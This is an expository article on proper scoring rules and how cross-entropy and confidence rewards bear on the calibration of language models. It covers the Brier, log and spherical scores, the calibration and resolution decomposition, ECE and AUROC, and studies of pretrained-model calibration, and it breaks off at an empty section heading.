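# Proper scoring rules as training losses and rewards for language models

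## Proper scoring rules and the three kinds of model confidence

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a stated probability against the actual outcome. It is proper if forecasters get their best average score by stating the probability they believe, and strictly proper if every other probability gives a worse average score. Meteorologists developed the idea for rain forecasts, and economists now use it to elicit people's beliefs. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, cite two public forecasting sites that grade forecasts this way, Good Judgment Open with the Brier score and Metaculus with the logarithmic score.

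Developers can apply proper scoring rules at two stages of training a language model. The first is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word or word piece across a very large body of text by minimising cross-entropy, the negative of the average logarithmic score. Developers then usually apply preference training, which pushes the model towards responses that people, or a model of their judgements, prefer. Many also use reinforcement learning, in which a grader marks the model's answers and training makes the well-marked ones more likely. Most of these rewards depend only on whether the answer is right, but some recent ones also apply a scoring rule to the confidence that the model writes beside its answer. How far either use of scoring rules makes a model's probabilities trustworthy depends on what the rule rewards and which of the model's several probabilities it applies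 to.

### What makes a scoring rule proper

*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) addressed the problem of hedging by weather forecasters. A forecaster who knows the scoring formula may find it easier to work out which forecast will score well than to predict the weather.

Some scoring rules reward forecasters for exaggerating their confidence. The linear score, for example, equals the probability a forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. A forecaster who states a probability q of rain scores q if it rains and 1 − q if it stays dry. If the true chance of rain is 0.7, stating 0.7 scores 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average, while stating 1 scores 0.70. The influential review *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005; journal version 2007) classifies the linear score as improper despite its intuitive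 appeal.

Three rules without this defect come up again and again. For an event that either happens or does not, they are:

| Rule | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log score | ln q | ln(1 − q) | higher is better, 0 is perfect |
| Brier score | (1 − q)² | q² | lower is better, 0 is perfect |
| Spherical score | q / √(q² + (1 − q)²) | (1 − q) / √(q² + (1 − q)²) | higher is better, 1 is perfect |

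The log score goes back to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952, and the spherical score to psychology in the 1960s. Brier's original formula summed the squared errors over every category (both rain and no rain), so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are double the ones in the table. Papers also differ on whether higher or lower scores are better. Waghmare and Ziegel treat scores as penalties, while Gneiting and Raftery treat them as rewards. The best report stays the same if the score is multiplied by a positive constant, or if its sign is flipped and the goal switches between minimizing and maximizing.

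That the Brier score is strictly proper takes two lines of algebra. If the true chance is p and the forecaster states q, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = q² − 2pq + p
= (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecaster cannot change p(1 − p). The other term is a square, so its minimum is zero, which it reaches only when q = p. If the true chance is 0.7, the expected scores for three different reports are as follows.

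| Stated probability | Brier (lower is better) | Log (higher is better) | Spherical (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.693 | 0.707 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | −0.611 | 0.762 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | −0.765 | 0.729 |

The truthful report scores best in every column. Its score is still not perfect because the event is uncertain. The 0.21 is p(1 − p), which no choice of q can remove.

A graph shows why such different-looking formulas share this property. For a fixed report q, the expected score is a straight line in the true chance p, since it is p times one number plus (1 − p) times another. With the Brier score turned into a reward (minus the squared error), a forecaster who always reports the true chance has an expected score of −p(1 − p). This curve is a bowl that reaches zero at both ends and −0.25 in the middle. The line for a report of 0.9 touches the bowl at p = 0.9 and lies below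 it everywhere else. At p = 0.7, the line is at −0.25 and the bowl is at −0.21, which are the figures in the table with their signs changed.

A curve is convex if it never dips below its tangent lines. Apart from some technical conditions, a scoring rule is proper exactly when it can be built from the tangents of a convex curve, and strictly proper when the curve also has no straight stretches. John McCarthy characterised proper rules for finitely many outcomes in 1956, and Leonard Savage published what is now called the Savage representation in 1971. Gneiting and Raftery proved a rigorous and more general version that also covers continuous quantities such as temperature. The gap between the curve and its tangent is the average score lost by misreporting. For the Brier score, this gap is the squared distance between q and p, and for the log score it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a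 standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

Any strictly convex curve gives a strictly proper rule, so there are infinitely many to choose from. The same report is best under all of them, but they can rank the other reports differently. In the table above, 0.5 and 0.9 are equally bad under the Brier score, while 0.5 is better under the log score and 0.9 is better under the spherical score. Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, and they see no way to avoid this.

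Gneiting and Raftery, drawing on work by Mark Schervish, connect these differences to decisions. Imagine many people who each act once the forecast passes their own threshold. One takes an umbrella at a 20% chance of rain, and another calls off a garden wedding at 85%. A misreport leads some of them to act wrongly, and a proper score amounts to a weighted sum of the resulting losses over all thresholds. The Brier score weights every threshold equally. The log score gives rapidly growing weight to thresholds near 0 and 1, which is why it penalizes overstating 0.7 as 0.9 more than understating it as 0.5. A forecaster who states 100% and is wrong gets a log score of minus infinity. The spherical score gives the most weight to thresholds in the middle.

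When there are many possible outcomes, the log score depends only on the probability that the forecaster gave to the one that occurred, while the Brier and spherical scores depend on the probabilities given to all of them. Gneiting and Raftery cite a proof by José Bernardo that, for continuous quantities and under mild conditions, every proper rule with this feature is a version of the log score.

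A scoring rule can be proper without being strictly proper. The zero-one score, which gives 1 if the outcome with the highest stated probability occurs and 0 otherwise, is one example. If the true chance is 0.7, reports of 0.51 and 0.99 both average 0.7, so a forecaster has no reason to prefer reporting 0.7 to either. Small adjustments can also make a proper rule improper. Meteorologists often report the Brier score as an improvement over a reference forecast, and Gneiting and Raftery point out that such skill scores are generally improper, although the gain from hedging shrinks as the number of forecasts grows.

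For a language model, the event in question is usually that its answer is right. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that a "true chance" is an odd idea here, because an answer is either correct or incorrect once the model has produced it. The uncertainty comes from the predictor's limited information and computation. In practice, p has to mean the frequency of right answers among cases the predictor cannot tell apart.

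### Calibration and informativeness

A predictor's score depends partly on which cases it can tell apart. Suppose a model answers equal numbers of questions about famous and obscure people. It gets 90% right for famous people and 50% for obscure people, so 70% overall. If it gave every answer a confidence of 70%, it would be perfectly calibrated, because 70% of its answers are correct. Its expected Brier score would be 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.

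It could also say 90% for the famous people and 50% for the obscure ones. These probabilities are calibrated too, but the expected scores in the two halves are 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which average to 0.17. The answers are the same, so accuracy is unchanged, and the improvement comes from informativeness, meaning how well the probabilities separate true answers from false ones.

The Brier score splits exactly into these parts. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets out the derivation, which groups forecasts by the figure stated and applies the same algebra as the proof above within each group:

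Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty.

Miscalibration is the average squared gap between each stated confidence and the accuracy of the answers given that confidence. Resolution measures informativeness and is the variance of those accuracies across the groups. Uncertainty is the overall accuracy times the overall error rate, here 0.21, and does not depend on the stated confidence. Stating 70% for every answer gives a score of 0 − 0 + 0.21 = 0.21, while stating 90% for one group and 50% for the other gives 0 − 0.04 + 0.21 = 0.17.

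A third model might overstate everything by ten points and say 100% and 60%. Its miscalibration is 0.01 and its resolution still 0.04, for a Brier score of 0.18. So a model that is wrong about every one of its probabilities can beat a perfectly calibrated one that says the same thing each time. (The log score would not forgive it: a tenth of its 100% claims are false, and each of those costs minus infinity.)

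The two faults also differ in how easy they are to repair. *Calibeating* (2022), a paper on how to improve on a given forecaster, shows that the part of the Brier score left after removing miscalibration is the best score that relabelling the forecasts can achieve. Somebody who noticed the ten-point excess could read "100%" as 90% and "60%" as 50% and get a score of 0.17. Relabelling can't improve a model that always outputs 70%, because its only label is already correct.

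Brier warned in 1950 that a good match between forecast and observed frequencies does not make forecasts useful, and that the most useful forecasts are generally near 0% or 100%. In his worked example, it rained on 3 of 10 occasions. The actual forecasts scored 0.19 on his doubled scale, while a constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.42. According to the survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021), Frederick Sanders split the Brier score into calibration and informativeness in 1963, and DeGroot and Fienberg showed twenty years later that proper rules in general split the same way. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) extended the result to forecasts with more than two possible outcomes. Better calibration and better informativeness therefore both improve the score under any strictly proper rule. Other authors use the terms refinement, sharpness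 or discrimination for informativeness, with slightly different definitions.

### What ECE and AUROC measure

Research on language models usually reports two other measures beside the Brier score. Expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width. It takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps with each bin weighted by its share of the answers:

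ECE = Σ (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer got higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes it as how often you would win a bet that the correct answer in such a pair has the higher confidence. At an AUROC of 0.5, confidence is no better than a coin flip at telling the two apart.

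Applied to the three ways of stating confidence in the example, the measures give:

| Stated confidence (famous / obscure) | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% / 70% | 0.21 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 90% / 50% | 0.17 | 0 | 0.74 |
| 100% / 60% | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.74 |

ECE does not distinguish the first two. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) notes the degenerate case in which ECE is zero and AUROC is at chance, and reports both measures for that reason. ECE would also make a poor training target by itself, because a model could bring it to zero by learning its average accuracy and reporting that as its confidence in every answer.

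ECE's second weakness, which *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) stresses, is that the result depends on the choice of bins, and researchers rarely justify that choice. Suppose the model said 69% for the famous people and 71% for the obscure ones. With ten equal bins, the two figures fall in different bins, and ECE is 0.21. With five, they share a bin, the errors cancel, and ECE is 0.

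AUROC has the opposite limitation. It uses only the order of the confidence figures, so it is the same for the second and third rows of the table. *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation* (2026) gives a more extreme example, in which two predictors are both right 65% of the time on some category of problems, but one reports 65% confidence and the other 99%. A measure based on ranking scores them equally. If a system may act without supervision above 95% confidence, however, the first predictor would never do so on these problems, while the second always would, despite being wrong 35% of the time.

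The Brier score penalizes both faults, but the score alone doesn't show which one is present. It also depends on accuracy. A model that is right 90% of the time and always says 90% scores 0.09, and one that is right half the time and always says 50% scores 0.25, though neither model's confidence helps identify which answers to doubt. Gneiting and Raftery note that scores are directly comparable only over the same set of situations. This restricts comparisons between language models, because two models that take the same test give different answers, and each model's confidence is about whether its own answers are correct.

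### Token probability, answer frequency and stated confidence

Researchers extract a model's confidence in at least three ways, which *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) classifies as probability-based, consistency-based and verbalized.

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or word piece) and picking one. Token probability uses these numbers as the measure of confidence. On a multiple-choice question, a researcher can read off the probability of the letter "B" directly, but a longer answer requires combining the probabilities of many tokens. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists several methods in use, including the likelihood of the whole sequence and a version that corrects for its length. Another difficulty is that the same answer can be worded in many ways, which split the probability between them.

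Answer frequency avoids that difficulty. The researcher asks the model the same question many times, groups the responses that agree in meaning, and measures confidence as the share of responses in the largest group, or in the group containing a particular answer. Early versions compared the wording of the answers; later ones use another model to judge whether two answers mean the same thing. The method requires many responses per question. It also measures consistency, and a model can consistently repeat the same mistake, so some researchers also check whether different models agree.

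Stated confidence is a probability that the model writes out, such as "80%". The model generates these characters as tokens, and the figure doesn't have to match either of the other two quantities. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a hybrid of these kinds of confidence. The method starts the model off with "0.", reads the probabilities of the ten digits that could come next, and averages the midpoints of the corresponding ranges, weighted by those probabilities. If the digit 8 has probability 0.6 and the digit 9 has 0.4, the result is 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.89.

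The distinction matters for training because cross-entropy acts on token probabilities, whereas the confidence rewards studied in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) score the confidence that the model states. Improving one need not improve the other, and measurements on existing models suggest that the two are often only loosely linked. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that the average log-probability of the answer's tokens explained only 4.9% of the variance in the confidence stated in the same run. The stated confidence was still fairly stable, correlating at 0.63 with the confidence that the model stated for the same answers in a separate run, so it mostly tracked something other than the probability of the answer's wording.

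The levels can also diverge. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compared token probability and stated confidence on the same items of MMLU-Pro, a test with ten options per question. Stated confidence averaged 25 to 60 percentage points above token probability and 60 to 78 points above accuracy, depending on the model. For Gemma-3-4B, a small model from Google, ECE was 0.50 with token probability and 0.78 with stated confidence. Rewording the request for confidence did not reverse the pattern. However, the questions were hard for these models, which got only 16% to 29% right, against 10% for guessing, and the overconfidence varied from task to task.

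Damani and colleagues report a model whose stated confidence and token probabilities were about equally inflated overall, but only the token probabilities helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The model was trained with a reward for correct answers alone on HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and it got 63% right. ECE was 0.37 for its stated confidence and 0.36 for the average token probability of its answers. AUROC was 0.50, or chance level, for stated confidence and 0.72 for token probability. The figures for stated confidence, including a Brier score of 0.37, are what one would expect from a model that wrote something close to 100% after every answer.

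This doesn't show that token probability is generally the better signal. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* cites a 2023 study in which stated confidence was better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling, a 2024 study in which token probability did better on less common questions, and a third study in which agreement among sampled answers beat stated confidence. Its own experiments offer a partial explanation for these mixed results, because changing the measurement method could change which signal appeared better even when the answers stayed the same.

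## How next-token cross-entropy rewards accurate probabilities

In pretraining, a model's loss on each token is −ln q, where q is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.11 when q is 0.9, 0.69 when q is 0.5 and 4.61 when q is 0.01. Training lowers the average of these losses, which is called the cross-entropy.

The model forecasts text, so the true probability p of a token is how often it follows the same context in the kind of text that the corpus samples. If three in ten writers finish a certain sentence with a popular misconception, the model scores best by assigning the misconception a probability of 0.3.

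For a single context, the average loss splits into two parts:

average loss = −Σ p(x) ln q(x)
= −Σ p(x) ln p(x) + Σ p(x) ln [p(x) / q(x)],

where the sums run over the possible next tokens x. The part that contains only p is the entropy of the text, the loss that would remain even for a model that knew every p(x) exactly. It corresponds to the p(1 − p) that no forecaster can remove from the Brier score. The rest is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the text's probabilities to the model's, and it is all that training can change.

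The KL divergence is never negative. For any positive number z, ln z is at most z − 1, and the two are equal only at z = 1. Putting q(x)/p(x) in place of z, and summing over the tokens that can occur, gives

−KL = Σ p(x) ln [q(x) / p(x)] ≤ Σ p(x) [q(x) / p(x) − 1] = Σ q(x) − Σ p(x) ≤ 0.

Equality requires q(x) = p(x) for every token, so the average loss is lowest exactly when the model's probabilities match the text's. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) applies the same reasoning to supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example responses with the same loss. It adds the condition that the training data must be representative of the task.

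### From single tokens to whole texts

The probability of a text is a product of conditional probabilities. For three tokens, this chain rule gives

P(x₁, x₂, x₃) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂).

The probability a model gives a text is the product of the probabilities it gives each token conditional on the tokens before it. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the losses on the tokens add up to the loss on the whole text. A model that gets every conditional probability right therefore gets the probability of every text right.

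Suppose that every text consists of a name (Ana or Ben), a verb (likes or hates) and a drink (tea or coffee), and that the earlier words don't affect the chances of the later ones. The table shows the sentence "Ana likes tea" word by word. The last three columns are averages over all the words that could have appeared in each position.

| Word | Text's probability | Model's probability | Loss on this sentence | Average loss | Entropy | KL divergence |
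|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| likes | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.511 | 0.592 | 0.500 | 0.092 |
| tea | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.611 | 0.082 |
| Whole sentence | 0.12 | 0.15 | 1.897 | 1.978 | 1.804 | 0.174 |

The model's loss on this sentence is 1.897, lower than the −ln 0.12 = 2.120 that the true probabilities would give, because the model happens to assign tea too high a probability. Over many sentences, however, the model's average loss is 1.978, while the true probabilities would average 1.804. The difference between these averages is the KL divergence, and it comes entirely from the verb and the drink.

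The Brier and spherical scores do not add up in this way. They are also impractical to compute for whole texts, because they depend on the probability of every possible outcome. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵ possible texts of ten tokens. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Shao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by scoring each token separately with the Brier or spherical rule and adding up the results. The sum is not the whole text's Brier or spherical score, but it is still minimized when every conditional probability is right.

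### Why an imperfect model can still be calibrated

No real model reaches that minimum, because it would have to assign the right probability to every token after every possible context. Calibration requires much less, since a model can be calibrated even if it gives every answer the same confidence. Training may therefore produce calibration long before it produces a perfect model of text.

Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) gave such a reason for predictions of yes-or-no events in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* They start from the fact that, for every strictly proper loss, a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no relabelling of its outputs would lower its expected loss. This can be proved by looking at all the cases in which the predictor gives probability v. If the predictor is calibrated, the event happens in a share v of them, and properness makes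 v the best label for the group. If the event happens in some other share w, replacing v with w lowers the loss.

For example, suppose a predictor always says 70% and the event happens 60% of the time. Its average cross-entropy is −0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 = 0.696. Predicting 60% instead lowers this to 0.673, without requiring any new knowledge about individual cases.

A neural network can't be expected to carry out every conceivable relabelling, such as one that moves 70.1% down and 70.2% up. The main theorem of Błasiok and colleagues therefore considers only gentle corrections, in which the amount η(v) added to a prediction v changes no faster than v itself. The post-processing gap is the most that any such correction can take off the expected loss. They measure miscalibration with the smooth calibration error, a relative of ECE that needs no bins. It is the largest average of (y − v) ×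 η(v) that any gentle η between −1 and 1 can produce, where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For the Brier score, they prove that

(smooth calibration error)² ≤ post-processing gap ≤ 2 × smooth calibration error.

If no gentle correction can lower the loss by more than 0.0001, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.01. In the example above, the smooth calibration error is 0.1, and relabelling lowers the Brier score by 0.1² = 0.01.

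The version for cross-entropy applies the corrections to the logit, ln [v / (1 − v)], which is the number a network computes before converting it to a probability. The gap is then at least twice the square of the smooth calibration error. The square makes this guarantee rather loose. Even if corrections could reduce the loss by only 0.02 per prediction, the calibration error could still be 0.1.

These proofs leave open whether training closes the gap. Błasiok and colleagues prove that it does for an idealised procedure that finds the best trade-off between a network's loss and its complexity. If the procedure penalises each unit of complexity by λ, and a correction adds at most one unit, the remaining gap cannot exceed λ. They offer only informal arguments that ordinary training does the same. A gentle correction takes just a few extra layers, so the developers of a leading model have probably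 found the improvement already, either through ordinary training or by enlarging the network.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, proved a corresponding equivalence for language models. Their theorem applies to any sorting of a model's possible responses into classes. The corrections multiply the probability of every response in the most probable class by a factor that depends on the model's confidence in that class, and then rescale all the probabilities to add up to 1. They then assume, informally, that pretraining leaves no easily learned correction unused. They find this plausible because it doesn't require the model to be close to the best possible one.

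### The rescaling argument

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) reaches a similar conclusion using a single parameter and basic calculus. Let A be the set of all texts to which the model gives a probability above some threshold. A contains a share q(A) of the model's own output and a share p(A) of the text it is trained to match. The paper measures miscalibration as the absolute difference between these shares, δ = |q(A) − p(A)|.

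Now multiply the probability of every text in A by a factor s, and divide all probabilities by Z = s q(A) + 1 − q(A) so that they still add up to 1. The loss on a text in A changes by −ln s + ln Z, and the loss on any other text changes by ln Z. The average loss is therefore

L(s) = L(1) − p(A) ln s + ln [s q(A) + 1 − q(A)],

and its derivative is

dL/ds = −p(A)/s + q(A) / [s q(A) + 1 − q(A)].

At s = 1, where the model is unchanged, the last denominator equals 1 and the derivative is q(A) − p(A), which has absolute value δ. So unless δ is zero, a small change in s would lower the loss. If 70% of the model's output falls in A but only 60% of the text does, the derivative is 0.1, and decreasing s lowers the loss. The best value of s is about 0.64, which lowers the loss by 0.023, the same reduction as relabelling 70% as 60% in the earlier example.

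The derivative is exact, but applying it to a pretrained model assumes that the network is flexible enough to approximate the rescaling and that training has settled at a point where no small rescaling lowers the loss. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that a small δ is a modest achievement. It concerns a single threshold, whereas ECE covers all levels of confidence, and a model that gives every text the same probability has a δ of zero even if it has learned nothing about the language.

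Another reason such corrections may not be easy is that a language model writes one token at a time. To make a whole class of texts less likely, it has to start shifting probabilities at the first token, which requires some estimate of how the text will continue. Nakkiran and colleagues expect calibration over the meaning of whole answers only where the model has such an estimate.

*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) studies a form of miscalibration that survives pretraining. A model's entropy, the average of −ln q over text it generates, should equal its average loss on human text. In base models of up to about 70 billion parameters, the entropy per token rose above the loss as the generated text grew longer. In training, the model is scored on contexts that people wrote, but in use it continues from its own slightly wrong tokens, so errors accumulate.

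Scale helped very little on the two collections of ordinary prose, and somewhat more on computer code. At a rate typical of the prose results, cutting the error by a factor of ten would take ten billion times as much data. Cao and colleagues cite an earlier proof that adjusting one parameter, a temperature applied to the probabilities of whole texts, would remove the mismatch without raising the loss. But computing the adjusted probabilities requires summing over every possible text, which is intractable. Even a one-parameter correction can evidently be far too hard for a network to compute, and the assumption that training leaves no easy gains doesn't cover such corrections.

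### Why a proper loss is not enough

All strictly proper losses have their minimum in the same place, yet training with different ones produces different models. Shao and colleagues trained translation and summarisation models with Brier and spherical losses, and also used these losses to fine-tune LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B. They report that changing only the loss could substantially improve the generated text. This result concerns text quality rather than calibration.

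The losses differ in how steeply they rise away from the minimum. In an example from Shao and colleagues, the right probabilities are 90.1% for one label and 0.1% for each of 99 others. A model that puts 100% on the first label gets a log score of minus infinity, compared with −0.778 for the right probabilities. Its spherical score is 0.9010 instead of 0.9011, a difference that gives training almost no signal to correct the error. Targets like these come from label smoothing, a common technique against overconfidence that moves a little probability from the observed label to all the others. The loss remains proper, but it rewards the smoothed probabilities instead of those of the data.

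A proper loss can be lower for a miscalibrated model than for a calibrated one. Błasiok and colleagues show this with logistic regression, a statistical model that minimises cross-entropy but can only make predictions that follow an S-shaped curve. In their example, two equally common classes lie along a line, the first spread evenly from −3 to 1 and the second from −1 to 3. Between −1 and 1 the chance of either class is exactly 50%, and beyond that range the class is certain. The best-fitting curve rises steadily through the middle, so it gives the second class more than 50% just to the right of zero and less than 50% just to the left. Logistic regression could instead predict 50% everywhere, which would be perfectly calibrated, but its cross-entropy would be higher because it would also predict 50% where the class is certain. A more flexible model could correct the curve and achieve both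 calibration and low cross-entropy.

### Overfitted classifiers

Flexible models can also fit their training data too closely. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) points out that proper losses guarantee calibration only at their minimum and with unlimited data. With limited data, the loss on the training examples can differ from the loss on new cases, and calibration on new cases depends on the loss on those cases.

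*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) is the classic demonstration that a network trained with cross-entropy can be overconfident on new data. They trained a 110-layer image classifier on 45,000 small pictures from CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories. Its expected calibration error (ECE) on test pictures was 16.5%, mostly because it was overconfident. Their explanation is that once a network classifies nearly all its training pictures correctly, it can keep lowering the training loss by raising its confidence. During one stage of training a variant of the same network, the error rate on test pictures fell from 29% to 27% while the test cross-entropy got worse.

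Guo and colleagues then divided all the network's logits by a single number, chosen on held-out pictures. This method, called temperature scaling, doesn't change any of the network's answers, but it cut the ECE to 1.3% and the test cross-entropy from 1.50 to 1.04. In the terms of Błasiok and colleagues, a simple adjustment could still greatly reduce the loss on new pictures after training. Training didn't push the network toward this adjustment because its high confidence was justified on the training pictures.

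Later work supports this reading. *The Calibration Generalization Gap* (2022) found that networks are often well calibrated on their training data throughout training, and that calibration worsens on new data by no more than accuracy does. It also notes that if a sufficiently large network trained on cross-entropy forever, its expected calibration error (ECE) on new data would converge to its error rate, as if it were 100% confident in every prediction. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026) reports that in experiments with the Muon optimizer, training ECE was close to zero while test ECE stayed high.

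Błasiok and colleagues cite evidence that newer image classifiers and language models are surprisingly well calibrated, unlike the networks Guo and colleagues studied. They attribute the change to the amount of data. Many language models go through their training text only once, so the loss on each passage is computed before the model has trained on it. Lowering the training loss is then practically the same as lowering the loss on unseen text.

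This protection weakens when developers run short of text and repeat it. In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026), the loss on held-out text reached its lowest point after roughly 9 to 14 passes and then rose, while the training loss kept falling. Larger models reached the turning point sooner. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) ran 100 passes over a corpus about 40 times smaller than the usual recommendation for the model's size. The held-out loss was lowest at pass 16 and ended well above its level after a single pass. Held-out loss can rise because a model has become less informative as well as because it is overconfident, and these measurements don't separate the two causes.

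*Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) fine-tuned models repeatedly on the same long worked solutions and measured their confidence more directly, using the entropy of their predictions on held-out solutions. The training loss approached zero, the held-out loss rose substantially, and the entropy fell, so the models became more confident while their predictions got worse by the log score. Yet their accuracy on reasoning tasks kept improving, much as the error rate of Guo's classifier had, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have kept repeating the data.

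## What pretrained models are calibrated about

Cross-entropy pushes a model's token probabilities towards the token frequencies in its training text. People who ask a model a question care about the probability that its answer is right, which is harder to obtain. The easiest case is a question the model can answer with a single token.

### Answers of one token

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) is an early, broad test of this case. The researchers used base models with 0.8, 3, 12 and 52 billion parameters. Each prompt listed the possible answers with letters, such as "(A) Barack Obama" and "(B) George Washington" for a question about the first US president, and the researchers recorded the probability the model gave each letter. The questions came from BIG-Bench, a large and varied collection of tasks, and from several other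 tests.

The largest models' probabilities closely matched how often the answers were right. Calibration generally improved with model size, and adding five solved examples to the prompt improved it further. However, Kadavath and colleagues saw no clear relation between accuracy and calibration across the BIG-Bench tasks, so a model could be well calibrated on tasks it performed badly on.

Calibration depended heavily on the question format. If the prompt doesn't list the options, a model may split the probability of one answer between "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", so no single token's probability measures its confidence in that answer. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" also made accuracy and calibration much worse, because even the 52-billion-parameter model chose it too rarely. To use "none of the above" correctly, a model has to judge independently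 whether each of the other options is right, whereas ordinary multiple choice only requires comparing a few concrete options.

Kadavath and colleagues tested such judgements more directly by showing the model one proposed answer and asking whether it was true or false. The largest model was well calibrated except near 0% and 100%, where it was overconfident. It did worse on answers it had generated itself. Solved examples in the prompt helped, but without them its probability for "true" tended to stay near 50% and was poorly calibrated.

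They also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer correctly. For each question they sampled 30 answers, marked each one right or wrong, and fitted an extra output of the network to these marks with cross-entropy, so a strictly proper rule scored the prediction itself. The table gives the results for the largest model, first after training on trivia questions alone and then after training on all four kinds of question.

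| Test questions | AUROC, trivia only | Brier, trivia only | AUROC, all four | Brier, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |

The predictor trained on trivia was very good at separating arithmetic problems the model could solve from those it could not, but its probabilities were miscalibrated. Training on arithmetic cut the Brier score from 0.194 to 0.042. On story completion, the trivia-trained predictor gave almost every question a low probability and scored 0.431, worse than the 0.25 that a constant 50% would have scored. Training with the proper loss produced good calibration on the kind of question in the training set, but much of that calibration was lost on other kinds.

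### Whole answers grouped by meaning

For longer answers, Nakkiran and colleagues measure confidence by how often the model gives the same answer. Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" 50 times, and 35 responses mean Canberra, 13 Sydney and 2 Melbourne, whatever their wording. The model's answer is the most common one, Canberra, and its confidence is 35/50 = 70%. The model is calibrated if it is right on 70% of the questions it answers with 70% confidence, and likewise for every other confidence level.

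In symbols, let q(z | x) be the probability that the model gives response z to question x. The probability of an answer k is the total over all the responses that mean k:

π(k | x) = Σ q(z | x), summed over responses z with meaning k.

Confidence is the largest of these values. A model may be calibrated in this sense under one grouping of the responses but not another. This kind of calibration also covers only the most common answer. Nakkiran and colleagues don't expect the whole distribution over answers to be calibrated, because with many possible answers a model would have to learn far too many corrections.

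On their theory, base models should be calibrated wherever the corrections that would lower their loss are easy to learn. Suppose that answers with a frequency of 70% are right only 60% of the time. The correction is then to multiply the probability of every response in the most common group by s = 0.64 and rescale. Token by token, the rule for this is

new probability of a token ∝ old probability × [s g + (1 − g)],

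where g is the chance that a response which continues with this token will end up in the most common group. Here is the rule at work on the first word of the answer about Australia.

| First word | Old probability | Chance that the answer will be Canberra (g) | Factor | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.35 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| It's | 0.50 | 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Sydney | 0.15 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |

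After "It's", the same rule lowers the probability of Canberra from 0.7 to 0.6. Canberra's total probability is then 0.30 + 0.50 × 0.6 = 0.60, as intended.

For "Canberra" and "Sydney", g is obvious. For "It's", the model has to estimate which city it will name before it has written the name. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that, if the values of g are available at each step, a small circuit of fixed depth can compute the corrected probabilities. They therefore predict that a base model will be calibrated on a set of questions if it can easily learn to predict its own distribution of answers from the question alone, even if it can't identify the right answer. A researcher can check this condition without an answer key because it involves only the model's own responses.

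Nakkiran and colleagues still have to assume that training finds such corrections, so the prediction needs testing.

### Short answers, sentences and chains of thought

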